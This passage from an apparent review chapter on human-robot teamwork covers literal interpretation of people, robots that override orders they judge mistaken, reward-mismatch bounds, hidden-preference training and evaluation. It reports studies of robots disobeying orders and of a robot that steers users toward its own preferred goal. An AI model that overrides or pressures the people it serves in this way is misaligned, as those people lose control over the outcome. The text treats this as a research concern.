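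A robot can mistakenly interpret a person literally when they are teaching, or assume they are teaching when they are just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that in any common-payoff game, literal interpretation is more robust than assuming the person is teaching, and experiments with human data supported this result.

A chain of best responses shows why. Let $L$ be a person who acts as if alone, and let the literal robot $R_L$ be the best response to $L$. Let the teacher $T$ be the best response to $R_L$, and let $R_T$ be the best response to $T$. If $J$ is the team's expected reward, then

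$$J(T, R_T) \ge J(T, R_L) \ge J(L, R_L) \ge J(L, R_T).$$

Each step replaces a best response with one that may be worse. A literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching and doesn't get it.

The block example gives concrete numbers. If 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, the average scores are as follows.

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
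|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Robot that expects teaching** | 1.2 | 2 |

On average, the robot should expect teaching only if more than half of the people teach. But the average doesn't show which people each robot fails. The literal robot never builds the wide shape. The robot that expects teaching builds it for everyone who wants it, but fails half of those who want the tall shape and aren't thinking about the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that such a robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. This matters most when the same person comes back, because they can learn to start on top to get the tall shape, whereas nothing they learn would make the literal robot build a wide one. For brief encounters with strangers, Milli and Dragan's result favours the literal robot.

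### When the true reward isn't on the robot's list

A robot can't learn a reward that $\Theta$ leaves out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) with a simulated person who gives the robot an order at every step. The robot infers the weights of several features from the orders so far. It then does what it calculates to be best for the person, even if that means disobeying.

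Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying a person is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot whose model includes the features the person cares about eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns which orders were mistakes. But if the model lacks some of those features, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient one.

Suppose a robot can carry plates slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its reward has only one feature, speed. The person orders medium speed because the plates rattle when the robot goes fast. A positive weight on speed makes fast the best choice, and a negative weight makes slow the best. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so the robot overrides the order every time. If the reward had a second feature for rattling, medium could be the best choice, and the robot could follow the order.

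Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the highest possible advantage over blind obedience. A designer who isn't sure whether someone cares about noise should therefore include it as a feature.

Designers will miss some features, so Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing ones. The robot in this test always picks the feature weights that make the orders so far most probable. Some set of weights can explain almost any single order, so the robot should nearly always obey the first order it gets. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks a feature, and it goes on obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test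 doesn't identify the missing feature, but it gives the robot a reason to defer to the person until someone does.

### When the person doesn't know either

An assistance game assumes that the person knows $\theta$, but there may be nobody who does. People have clear preferences in familiar situations and vague or conflicting ones elsewhere, and what they say they want is often a simplification. Suppose someone asks a robot to tidy the living room and confirms the request when the robot checks. If the robot assumes they know their whole reward, it will ask nothing more and might clear away a half-finished jigsaw. If it assumes they have only a partial picture, it will go on to ask about cases where tidiness conflicts with something else, such as whether they would still want the room tidy if that meant removing the children's project.

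One reply is that many tasks don't raise this problem, because the person does know the reward. Someone who wants soup knows that they want soup, and the participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study knew which house they were building.

Another approach is to treat what people say as noisy evidence, so that the robot still has some doubt after a "yes" and a reason to ask more. This makes the robot more careful, but the approach still assumes that the person has a fixed answer. Someone who has never thought about the jigsaw may give an answer that depends on how the robot phrases the question, and repeating the question won't help.

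A more ambitious reply is to let $\theta$ stand for what the person would want after thinking it over. That is probably closer to what a good assistant should aim for, but it gives up the assumption that made the game manageable, which is that the person knows $\theta$. Malik and colleagues' update needs a person who can compare their actions under the true $\theta$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change between rounds, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when an adversary can choose each preference based on earlier rounds. The guarantee for fixed sequences doesn't cover people who work out what they want while the robot helps them, because their preferences depend on what has happened so far, even though they aren't adversaries.

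## What goes wrong when the goals differ, and how a robot can respond

In an assistance game, the robot's only goal is the person's goal. Most robots also have a task reward that a designer wrote, and the person working beside them may want something else.

A robot and a person may differ only in how much weight they give to the same things, such as time and effort. Better estimates of the weights can fix this. A hidden preference is harder to handle, because the task reward has no term for it. For example, someone may dislike onions while the robot's reward counts only finished soups. A person's goal can also change midway, say from making a smoothie to making a parfait, and what the robot has learned about the goal then becomes misleading. Finally, interests can be opposed, as when a robot car and a human driver both need the same gap in traffic. Even if the car knows the driver's reward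 and plans around their response, only one of them can take the gap.

### How much a small difference can cost

Suppose the robot's reward $R_R$ and the person's reward $R_H$ never differ by more than $d$ on any joint trajectory. Let $\xi_R$ be the best joint trajectory under the robot's reward and $\xi_H$ the best under the person's. If the person carries out their half of the robot's plan, their own reward is

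$$R_H(\xi_R) \;\ge\; R_R(\xi_R) - d \;\ge\; R_R(\xi_H) - d \;\ge\; R_H(\xi_H) - 2d.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because no trajectory scores higher than $\xi_R$ under the robot's reward. The person therefore loses at most $2d$ compared with their favourite trajectory. They lose the full $2d$ if two trajectories tie under the robot's reward and the robot picks the one whose value to the person is $d$ below that reward, while the other's is $d$ above it.

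If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a designer can estimate $d$ by multiplying the possible error in each weight by the largest total that the feature can reach, and adding the results. If the weight on a minute of the person's work may be wrong by 0.1 points, and no plan asks for more than 30 minutes, then $d$ is 3 points and the person can lose at most 6. A missing feature has an error equal to its whole weight, so $d$ is small only if the person cares little about that feature. The bound still holds when interests are opposed, but $d$ is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

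### Why a difference of 3 can cost 10

The bound assumes the person follows the robot's plan, but people with a preference often act on it. Suppose a robot and a person each fetch ingredients for a soup. The task reward is 10 if both bring onions, 8 if both bring tomatoes, and 0 if they bring different things, because nobody wants the mixture. The person privately adds 3 for tomato soup. Each cell lists the task reward first and the person's own reward second.

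| | Person brings onions | Person brings tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot brings onions** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot brings tomatoes** | 0, 0 | 8, 11 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 3. If the person goes along with onions, they get 10 instead of 11, a loss well below the limit of 6. If they start on tomatoes while the robot sticks to onions, the team carries out half of each plan, and the task reward falls from 10 to 0 and the person's own reward from 11 to 0. Even if the private bonus were 2.01, so that the person preferred tomatoes by only 0.01, a mismatch would still reduce the task reward from 10 to 0.

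Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the person can reasonably hold out for tomatoes. They should bring onions only if they are more than 52 per cent sure that the robot will. The robot faces a similar choice. If it thinks the person will bring tomatoes with probability $q$, it should switch to tomatoes when

$$8q > 10(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.$$

If the robot counted the person's reward instead, the threshold would be 48 per cent. A planner that assumes perfect collaboration never calculates $q$, because it has already assigned onions to the person. It can replan after every step and still predict that the person will put the tomato down.

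### Training with partners who want something else

The training pools in earlier sections include partners with different conventions and skill levels, but all of these partners pursue the task reward. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave some partners other rewards, a method they call Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

It starts from a game with two rewards. The agent that will later work with people has a policy $\pi_a$ and maximises the task reward $R_t$. Its partner has a policy $\pi_w$ and maximises a hidden reward $R_w$, which only the partner can see. A solution is an equilibrium of this game:

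$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_w) \ge J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w \mid R_w), \qquad J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \ge J(\pi_a, \pi_w^* \mid R_t),$$

where $J$ is the expected total of the reward after the bar, and the inequalities hold for every alternative $\pi_w$ and $\pi_a$.

Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing has a hidden reward that can account for it. They take the person's habits as given, compute the agent's best response, and treat the agent as part of the environment. They then choose a reward under which those habits are the best policy for a noisily rational player. At temperature $T$, an action the person chooses half as often as their favourite gets a value $T \ln 2$ lower. Because hidden rewards can explain any habit, the result doesn't predict which rewards people have. It also applies only to people whose choices depend solely on the current state of the game, so it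 leaves out someone who stops using tomatoes because two earlier soups were ruined.

The researchers defined each partner's reward as a weighted sum of game events, such as picking up an onion, putting it in a pot or delivering a soup. They drew each weight at random from a short list. In the onion-only kitchens, for example, the weight for picking up an onion was −10, 0 or 10, and the weight for the task reward was 0 or 1, so the score did not count toward some partners' reward. They trained 36 partners in this way. Many behaved alike, so the researchers picked 18 one at a time, each time adding the partner that made the group's event counts most varied. They completed the pool with 18 partners that pursued the task reward. When they instead kept all 36, the near-duplicates lowered the final agent's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit from about 107 to between 80 and 89.

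The final agent then trained with partners chosen at random from the pool. It had a memory, so it could infer a partner's goal from their earlier moves. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, it still maximised the task reward, so it had a reason to accommodate a partner's preference only when doing so raised the score. If someone wanted nobody else to touch the heirloom plates, such a robot would leave them alone only if touching them slowed the work.

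### The tomato kitchen

Yu and colleagues designed the Distant Tomato kitchen to expose this problem. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool therefore learned to make only onion soup. When the final agent met someone making tomato soup, it put onions in their pot.

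The researchers compared their agent with three others. One was trained by Fictitious Co-Play, and the other two were trained by maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) and trajectory diversity (TrajDiv), which encourage more variety in the training pool. The table shows average scores with scripted partners in the first two rows and with people in the last. The scripted partners differed from all the partners in the training pool. Scores are comparable only within a row.

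| Partner in Distant Tomato | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajDiv | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only puts tomatoes in pots | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Splits time between tomatoes and deliveries | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| People told to score as high as possible | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |

With the tomato-only partner, the earlier methods made about one soup a game and the new one made about fourteen. Some of this difference may come from extra rewards during training. In this kitchen, agents earned points for fetching a tomato when a partly filled pot held only tomatoes, and lost points for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards encouraged agents to help with a tomato soup but not to start one, so an agent whose practice partners never made tomato soup had little chance to learn to help. The designers had also anticipated the preference they later tested, but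 nobody can anticipate the preferences of everyone who might use a household robot.

Sixty volunteers took part, twelve in each of five kitchens. They first played freely with the four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. Each volunteer then played 24 games, with instructions to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had disliked partners so fast that the human player could contribute little.

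In the free-play stage, people clearly preferred the new agent in four kitchens and ranked it second to MEP in Coordination Ring. Yu and colleagues treat these rankings as the main result, which makes sense when the score leaves out part of what people want. In the scored games, the new agent did clearly better in two kitchens, averaging 157 points in Counter Circuit, against 136 for the next best agent, and 383 in Many Orders, which has three pots, against 324. It did better because it passed onions over the counter and used a middle pot that the other agents neglected. Neither tactic has much to do with hidden preferences.

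In Distant Tomato, the new agent had no advantage in points (last row of the table). People who want a high score have good reason to make onion soup, whichever soup they prefer. The agent did respond to people who started with tomatoes, correctly adding a tomato to their pot 1.4 times a game on average, which the other agents never did. The study is therefore good evidence that training with biased partners produces a more flexible teammate, but weaker evidence about whether people with a strong preference get what they want.

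### What has followed

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, turned partners with hidden preferences into a test for other agents. Each partner's reward is the task reward plus a weighted sum of events, which keeps it from sabotaging the game. Since some partners are harder to help than others, they score an agent $\pi$ with partner $\pi_w$ as

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)},$$

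where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w)$ is an agent trained specifically for that partner. An agent that earns 60 points when a specialist would earn 80 therefore scores 0.75.

Of five training methods ranked by how well the resulting agents played with people, Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring. Testing the agents with hidden-preference partners instead of people gave exactly the same ranking in Counter Circuit, where a human proxy was much less accurate. Both tests came close to the human ranking in Coordination Ring. The evidence is limited to five methods and two kitchens, but a designer without recordings of people could reasonably use hidden-preference partners for testing. In a football game with three attackers, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 0.80 and the other pool-based methods 0.75 to 0.81, so its advantage doesn't seem to carry over to every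 game. The methods also did worse with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used the hidden-reward game to train an agent that adapts over several games with the same partner. They paired each biased partner with an agent trained to respond to it and recorded their games. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then learned to predict the responding agent's next action from a record of earlier games. With a new partner, the record starts empty and grows after each game, while the network doesn't change. The researchers report that this agent did better than Hidden-Utility Self-Play with new simulated partners, that people preferred it, and that it recovered when the partner suddenly changed. The agent adds a game to the record only when the game is over, so it has less information to use when someone changes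 their mind halfway through.

Two papers from May 2026 train agents to combine short, reusable skills. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* argues that earlier methods, including Hidden-Utility Self-Play, cope poorly with partners whose strategies change. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, an agent of this type earned 22 to 47 per cent more joint reward with real people than an earlier skill-based agent. Joint reward would count a soup as a success even if the person disliked it.

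### Follow, lead or find out who will yield

The simplest response when goals differ is for the robot to follow the person. In the soup example, this gives a task reward of 8 instead of 10, and the person gets the 11 they wanted. To follow well, the robot must know what the person prefers. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe cross-training, in which the person and the robot practise in a virtual environment and then swap roles. In its normal role the robot learns how the person acts, and after the swap it learns what they would like it to do. The method improved measures of teamwork and people's trust in the robot.

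Training separately for every person becomes tedious in complex tasks. In pilot studies, people mostly followed a few dominant strategies, so the researchers sorted recorded demonstrations into types and had the robot work out each new person's type.

Leading makes sense when the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as that a bottle is too heavy for its gripper. The person would probably change their mind if they knew this too. This reason for leading doesn't apply when the person just likes tomatoes, because the robot has no information that would make their choice a mistake.

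Leading can also reduce the task reward. Suppose the robot insists on onions and the person yields with probability $y$. The expected task reward is $10y$, compared with 8 for following, so insisting is better only if $y$ is above 80 per cent. It is never better by the person's own reward. But if the robot can show that it would prefer onions, watch the reaction, and switch to tomatoes with a loss of 1 point, the expected task reward is $10y + 7(1-y)$. That is more than 8 whenever $y$ is above one third, so being able to back down makes a short attempt at leading worthwhile with many more people.

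Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that makes this kind of attempt. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles, and the robot considers the other bottle better. In the model, each person has an adaptability $\alpha$, the probability at each step that they switch to the other bottle when the robot is visibly heading for it. The robot estimates both the person's goal and their $\alpha$ from the joystick. If it starts with equal probabilities for $\alpha$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one clear refusal to switch, and to 0.17 after a second.

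When two partners try to carry a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so a planner rewarded for finishing has a reason to give way. With a joystick, the robot could ignore the person, so the researchers added a penalty for disagreement to its reward. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement carried a penalty of 0.32. The extra point outweighs the penalty for three steps of disagreement (0.96) but not for four (1.28). If we ignore the length of the path, the robot should insist with someone whose $\alpha$ is 0.75, who disagrees for 1.3 steps on average, and give in to someone whose $\alpha$ is 0.25, who disagrees for four.

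Fifty-one people tried one of three robots. Each person first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal.

- The fixed robot always went to its own favourite. It had the best performance by definition, and people trusted it least.
- The following robot helped people reach the bottle they wanted. Only two of its 17 users ever switched.
- The mutually adapting robot persuaded 12 of its 16 users to switch at least once, and nine of them were still going for the robot's bottle in the last of three trials.

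People's trust in the adapting robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the fixed robot. It was not significantly different from trust in the following robot, but groups of 16 and 17 are too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust. The researchers had told users of the two adapting robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. That warning could have made users more forgiving when the robot disobeyed, so the way the researchers introduced the robots may explain part of the fixed robot's low rating.

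The participants who switched had no independent sign that the robot's bottle was better, because it was better only under the robot's reward function. So the experiment shows that many people will give way to a persistent robot, which is useful if the robot is right but worrying otherwise. In simulations with users who never adapt, the robot also sometimes reached its own preferred goal, because it was nearly there by the time it inferred that they wouldn't switch. A designer who wants people to be able to overrule the robot should have it test their reaction early, while both options are still open.

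### Reading stubbornness from force

When a robot and a person are in physical contact, the robot can also use how hard they push. Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024), in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, consider a robot that escorts a patient through a hospital. The two may disagree about where to walk, and the robot yields more the more stubborn the patient seems. For turning, the estimate of stubbornness is

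$$x = \frac{|F|}{F_{\max}}\left(1 - \frac{|\omega_{\text{asked}} - \omega_{\text{done}}|}{\Delta_{\max}}\right).$$

$F$ is the sideways force, $\omega_{\text{asked}}$ is the turn the robot thinks the person wanted a moment ago, $\omega_{\text{done}}$ is the turn the robot then made, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible gap between the two turns.

In a simulation, the person wants to avoid a puddle and pushes with 3, then 4, then 5 newtons. The estimate of the person's stubbornness settles at about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.5, and the pair swerve by about half a metre. This shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that it measures stubbornness, because the simulated force followed a script and didn't respond to the robot. Schneider and colleagues leave a study with people for later.

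The formula also contradicts their assumption that people become more stubborn the further the robot departs from what they asked. If someone pushes with half the maximum force and the robot turns exactly as asked, the estimate of their stubbornness is 0.5. If the robot misses by half the largest possible gap, the estimate drops to 0.25. A robot that ignores the person would therefore rate them as less stubborn and yield even less. A strong push also may not be a sign of stubbornness, since the person may have seen the puddle before the robot did.

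### When the goal changes midway

A robot that assumes a person's goal is fixed, and keeps multiplying the evidence for it, becomes very slow to revise its estimate. Suppose each observation is 2.7 times as likely under the goal it fits as under the alternative. After 14 observations in favour of onions, the odds are about a million to one for onions. If the person then changes to tomatoes, 14 more observations only bring the odds back to even. If the robot instead allows a 1 per cent chance of a change before every observation, tomatoes become the more probable goal after four. But the robot is then never quite certain of the goal, and a few odd movements can mislead it.

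Some steps stay useful after a change of goal. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad can put them in a stew instead, so forgetting all the earlier steps would be wasteful. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to identify which steps to keep.

1. The robot keeps up to three selections from the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe.
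2. After every new action, it adds the action to each selection and checks whether the result still fits a recipe it knows.
3. If none of them fits, it concludes that the goal has changed.
4. It then drops the actions that appear in the fewest recipes until the rest, together with the latest action, fit some recipe again.
5. It plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with many of the remaining recipes.

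As in the cooking tasks described earlier, this leads the person to reveal their goal sooner. The robot can't detect a change from salad to stew while the person is doing steps that both recipes share, but its help with those steps is useful for either recipe.

The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. When the simulated person changed their mind, the method settled on the right goal sooner than a standard filter that allows for changing goals, and the team wasted fewer steps. Both results held when the person made a mistake 10 per cent of the time.

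In one demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher began making a berry smoothie, then put yoghurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon recognised that the new goal was a parfait, while the standard filter identified it only at the last step. The robot needs a complete list of recipes and must take turns with the person. Each decision took 2 to 5 seconds, which is acceptable for cooking but too slow for carrying a table.

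### When to stop assuming a shared reward

One departure from the plan tells the robot little, but repeated departures often form a pattern.

| What the robot observes | Likely explanation | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Departures in no consistent direction | The person makes mistakes | Keep the shared reward and plan for more mistakes |
| The same departure after every replan | A different goal or convention | Infer the goal and follow it |
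| The person undoes the robot's work or pushes harder | A hidden preference, or something the robot hasn't seen | Yield, then ask |
| Actions that fitted one goal no longer do | A new goal | Keep only the evidence that still fits |
| Actions that fit no goal on the list | A missing goal or feature | Defer to the person |
| The person blocks moves that would raise the robot's reward | Opposed interests | Give the person a separate reward |

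The robot also needs a threshold for acting on these signs, which was 56 per cent in the soup example. Suppose the robot starts out 90 per cent sure of onions, and someone making tomato soup is eight times as likely to pick up a tomato as someone making onion soup. After the first tomato, the probability of tomato soup is 47 per cent, just below the threshold. After the second it is 88 per cent, and the robot should switch.

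If a robot with noisy sensors relies only on a probability threshold, it can switch back and forth between conclusions about what a person is doing. The assembly robot built by Huang and colleagues concludes that someone is working on a part only when the probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, and it keeps that conclusion until the probability falls below 0.25. If the robot infers that the person wants to guide it by hand, it moves towards them but keeps checking, and turns back if the hand is heading elsewhere.

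In a test with ten participants, people used an average of 9 joules with this check and 20 without it in trials where the robot had misread them at least once. But the full system took 167 seconds per task, compared with 64 when people guided the robot by hand throughout and 103 when it worked alongside them without hand guidance. The full system left no failed assemblies, while the robot without hand guidance left 1.8 per trial. People also used much less force with the full system than when they did all the guiding.

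Until the robot has enough evidence to choose, it can often do something that helps either way. After the first tomato, it could fetch a dish, which both soups need. If it puts an onion in the pot instead and the person adds a tomato, nobody can take either out.

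## Testing the team with real people

A robot can plan and yield exactly as its designer intended and still be a poor partner. Before putting a person next to it, the designer can find many of its faults by testing it with a series of partners, each less like the robot than the last.

| Partner in the test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the robot | Bugs, lack of skill, a reward that leads to bad behaviour even when both partners follow it | Arbitrary conventions, because the copy has the same ones |
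| Robots from separate training runs | Arbitrary conventions, confusion in unfamiliar states | Trouble with slow or careless partners, or with other goals |
| A human proxy | Reliance on a fast, accurate partner | Trouble with rare habits, or with a partner who learns |
| Scripted partners with odd preferences | Inability to cope with goals outside the task reward | Preferences that nobody thought to script |
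| People | Annoyance, distrust, and a person who does all the adapting | Rare events, and anything that takes longer than the study |

Success at one stage of testing is weak evidence of success at the next, so scores are more useful reported separately than pooled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report results for each kitchen with separately trained partners and with human proxies.

Scripted partners can reproduce human behavior that proxies miss. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs after noticing that models trained to imitate whole recorded games missed many of the ways people behave. Besides the partners who insist on tomatoes, they scripted some who keep putting onions or dishes on the counters. A scripted partner has to differ from every partner in the training pool, as theirs did, or a good result might only show that the robot had already trained with that partner.

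A scripted test can also be much shorter than a game. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small piece of a program at a time. The designer looks for unusual things a partner might do and unusual states the team might reach, and checks that the robot does something reasonable in each. Average reward is a poor substitute for these tests, because a robot that scores 200 in 99 games and then freezes and scores 0 in the hundredth still averages 198.

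Only trials with people show how the person feels and what they learn, but details such as the order of play can affect the results. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, the best agent averaged a higher score than the human expert. Participants played with the expert after all the agents, when they had the most practice. This probably helped the expert's score, so the order doesn't explain the agent's lead. However, only eight participants played with the expert, which is too few to settle which partner scores higher.

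### What to measure

Task reward and completion time are the easiest things to record. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) cautions that total time doesn't tell the full story and that researchers haven't agreed on what else to measure. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) offers a useful set, for a task in which a person and a robot place nine workpieces:

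- idle time, the percentage of the task during which the robot, or the person, does nothing;
- concurrent activity, the percentage during which both are active;
- functional delay, the percentage that passes between the end of one agent's action and the start of the other's;
- the number of actions each performs, a rough measure of who does the work;
- collisions, meaning moments when the two come closer than a set distance.

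Other researchers define these terms differently. In the 2022 paper, functional delay is only the time the robot takes to start reaching after the person has withdrawn their hand. A "collision" in the list above may involve no contact. Comparing robots from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines its measures.

*Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defines fluency as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team, and sets out questionnaires and timing measures for it. Hoffman found that people's ratings of fluency correlate strongly with idle time and functional delay, so these timings give a reasonable first estimate of how fluent a team will seem to people. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues used both questionnaires and timing measures in their scooter experiment.

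Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked people how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled a robot seemed. These questions cover performance but not whether the robot is pursuing what the person wants, so someone could give high ratings to a robot that reliably makes an onion soup they hate.

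These measures don't show whether the partners help each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes measuring how much each agent relies on the other's actions to reach the shared goal. The researchers paired leading Overcooked agents with human models and with people, and found consistently low reliance even when the score was high. In a roomy kitchen, two cooks who ignore each other can serve plenty of soup, so a high score there isn't evidence of cooperation, though some people may prefer to work independently.

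### When the person does all the adapting

Suppose one person plays six games in a loop-shaped kitchen with robot A, and an equally skilled person plays six with robot B. Before the sixth game, the designer erases what each robot has learned about its partner. The numbers are invented.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Soups in the first game | 6 | 8 |
| Soups in the fifth game | 12 | 11 |
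| Head-on meetings in the fifth game | 18 | 18 |
| Meetings in which the person backed up | 18 | 9 |
| Soups in the sixth game, after the erasure | 12 | 9 |

Erasing robot A's memory changes nothing, so the person did all the learning behind that team's six extra soups. The person also backed up every time they met the robot. Erasing robot B's memory removes two of its team's three extra soups, so those two depended on what the robot had learned. A designer who looks only at the fifth game will miss this difference and choose robot A.

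Robot A may still suit someone who will work with it for years. But in a shop where a new person arrives every day, the team will start at 6 soups instead of 8 each time. The designer can weigh this only if the trial records who gave way and includes a first game with someone new.

### Robots that learn teamwork from demonstrations

Most of the studies with separately trained partners and proxies took place in cartoon kitchens. Recent tests with robot arms mostly use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Their designers don't specify a shared reward or compute a joint trajectory, and the division of work and the timing are implicit in the demonstrations. Because designers have no reward to inspect, they depend even more on tests.

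Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 13 simulated tasks for *HRIBench*. They used 50 examples per task to adapt two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, and a smaller imitation model called ACT. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a physical two-armed robot for *HABIT*. They recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which one operator steered the robot while another person worked beside it, and trained π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.6 on these recordings. Both teams sorted their tasks by the person's role.

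| What the person does | HRIBench role and best success rate | HABIT role and π0.5's success rates | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs the robot | Instructor, 53% | Supervisor, 95% and 70% | Follows the wrong cue, or acts before the cue is complete |
| Shares a task with it | Collaborator, 50% | Collaborator, 95% and 45% | Acts before the person has finished |
| Gets in its way | Intruder, 10% | Coworker, 65% and 85% | Carries on, and may collide |

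The last row is the least comparable because HRIBench's intruders deliberately disrupt the task, whereas HABIT's coworkers only reach into the same space while doing their own work.

All three models in HRIBench succeeded in 10 per cent of the Intruder trials, although they performed the steps in the correct order every time. GR00T also had a perfect score for response delay. A robot that simply carries on with its task can score well on both measures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that simulated people don't capture the variety of real ones and that nobody should treat the benchmark as a safety test. They also ran 30 trials with a small physical arm, trained on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks. It succeeded 3 times, or 13 times when it had first been trained on simulated examples of the same tasks.

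HABIT counts a trial as a success only if, at every step, the robot handles the object correctly, acts in the right order and on the right cue, and touches neither the person nor anything they are holding. In the Coworker tasks, π0.5 drew back in all 92 cases where the person's arm entered its workspace, yet it failed 35 per cent of the waste-sorting trials. Most of those failures must have come from handling the rubbish. Judged by its low success rate alone, the robot would have seemed bad at working with people.

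The way demonstrators behaved around people strongly affected how the robot behaved. In an early version of waste sorting, the operators stopped the arm when the person came near but didn't pull it back, and the trained robot often collided with people. When the operators began pulling the arm back, the robot learned to do the same. Models trained on demonstrations with nobody else present did worse, especially in the Coworker tasks.

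One person ran all the main trials, following a set procedure, so the success rates are for a partner whose behaviour fits the robot's training. When that person wore colours absent from the training data, π0.5's average success fell from 76 to 65 per cent, and with people of other builds it fell to 64. With two people sorting waste at once, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases. Both collisions happened when the two moved at the same time. None of these trials involved a person with a hidden preference.

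### Moving before the person is ready

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, explain why such robots act too early. The models produce a chunk of movements at a time, here 16, and the robot carries out some or all of them before looking again. Suppose the robot is holding a screwdriver and waiting for the person to put out a hand. Some chunks in the training data start during the wait and end after the handover has begun, so the model learns that it can start a handover when the picture shows someone who isn't ready. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

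The length of a chunk affects how often it runs into the handover. If a wait lasts 100 movements, a 16-movement chunk does so from the last 15 starting points, or 15 per cent of them. If the robot carries out only the first four movements of each chunk, that falls to 3 per cent.

Leakage first causes a false start, in which the robot drifts towards the person. The robot may then complete the handover, which is a false commitment. Wrong commitments also include errors of choice, such as picking up the wrong screwdriver. To count false commitments, the researchers had someone sit still for five minutes in front of a robot that was ready to hand something over. The robot made an average of 2.8 false commitments when it carried out all 16 movements and 0.1 when it carried out four.

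Looking again so often makes the robot hesitant and jerky, so the study also tested steering. The robot generates 16 candidate chunks, favours those that keep the gripper near a place where the demonstrators waited, and gently pulls the gripper towards that place. This reduced false commitments to zero, even when the robot made all 16 movements before looking again.

Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four movements at a time, and the other 12 with steering. The steered robot was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. However, it made more small mistakes and bumped people's hands eight times, versus once for the other version. Most of these were light touches, and nobody complained about them in the interviews. The questionnaires on workload, usability and fluency showed no significant differences, so a study that relied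 on questionnaires alone would have missed the collisions. Usability was below average for both versions, perhaps because the robot needed a reset about once per radio.

Song and colleagues met the same problem when their robot acted before the person had pointed at anything. They varied how long the person waited before pointing in the training examples, up to 30 seconds, and the trained robot then waited as long as four minutes. It also carried out only four movements at a time, which probably helped. Xu and colleagues argue that more examples of waiting make false starts rarer but don't remove the cause.

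Learning teamwork seems to take more demonstrations than learning to handle objects. On the radio task, π0.5 made no handling errors after 20 demonstrations but needed up to 60 for reliable handovers. Each result comes from only five trials.

### After a mistake

Robots will keep making mistakes, so a test should also cover what happens after one. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held the piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once. After a failure, the robot either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and asked for help, or explained the error, apologised and made any repair needed.

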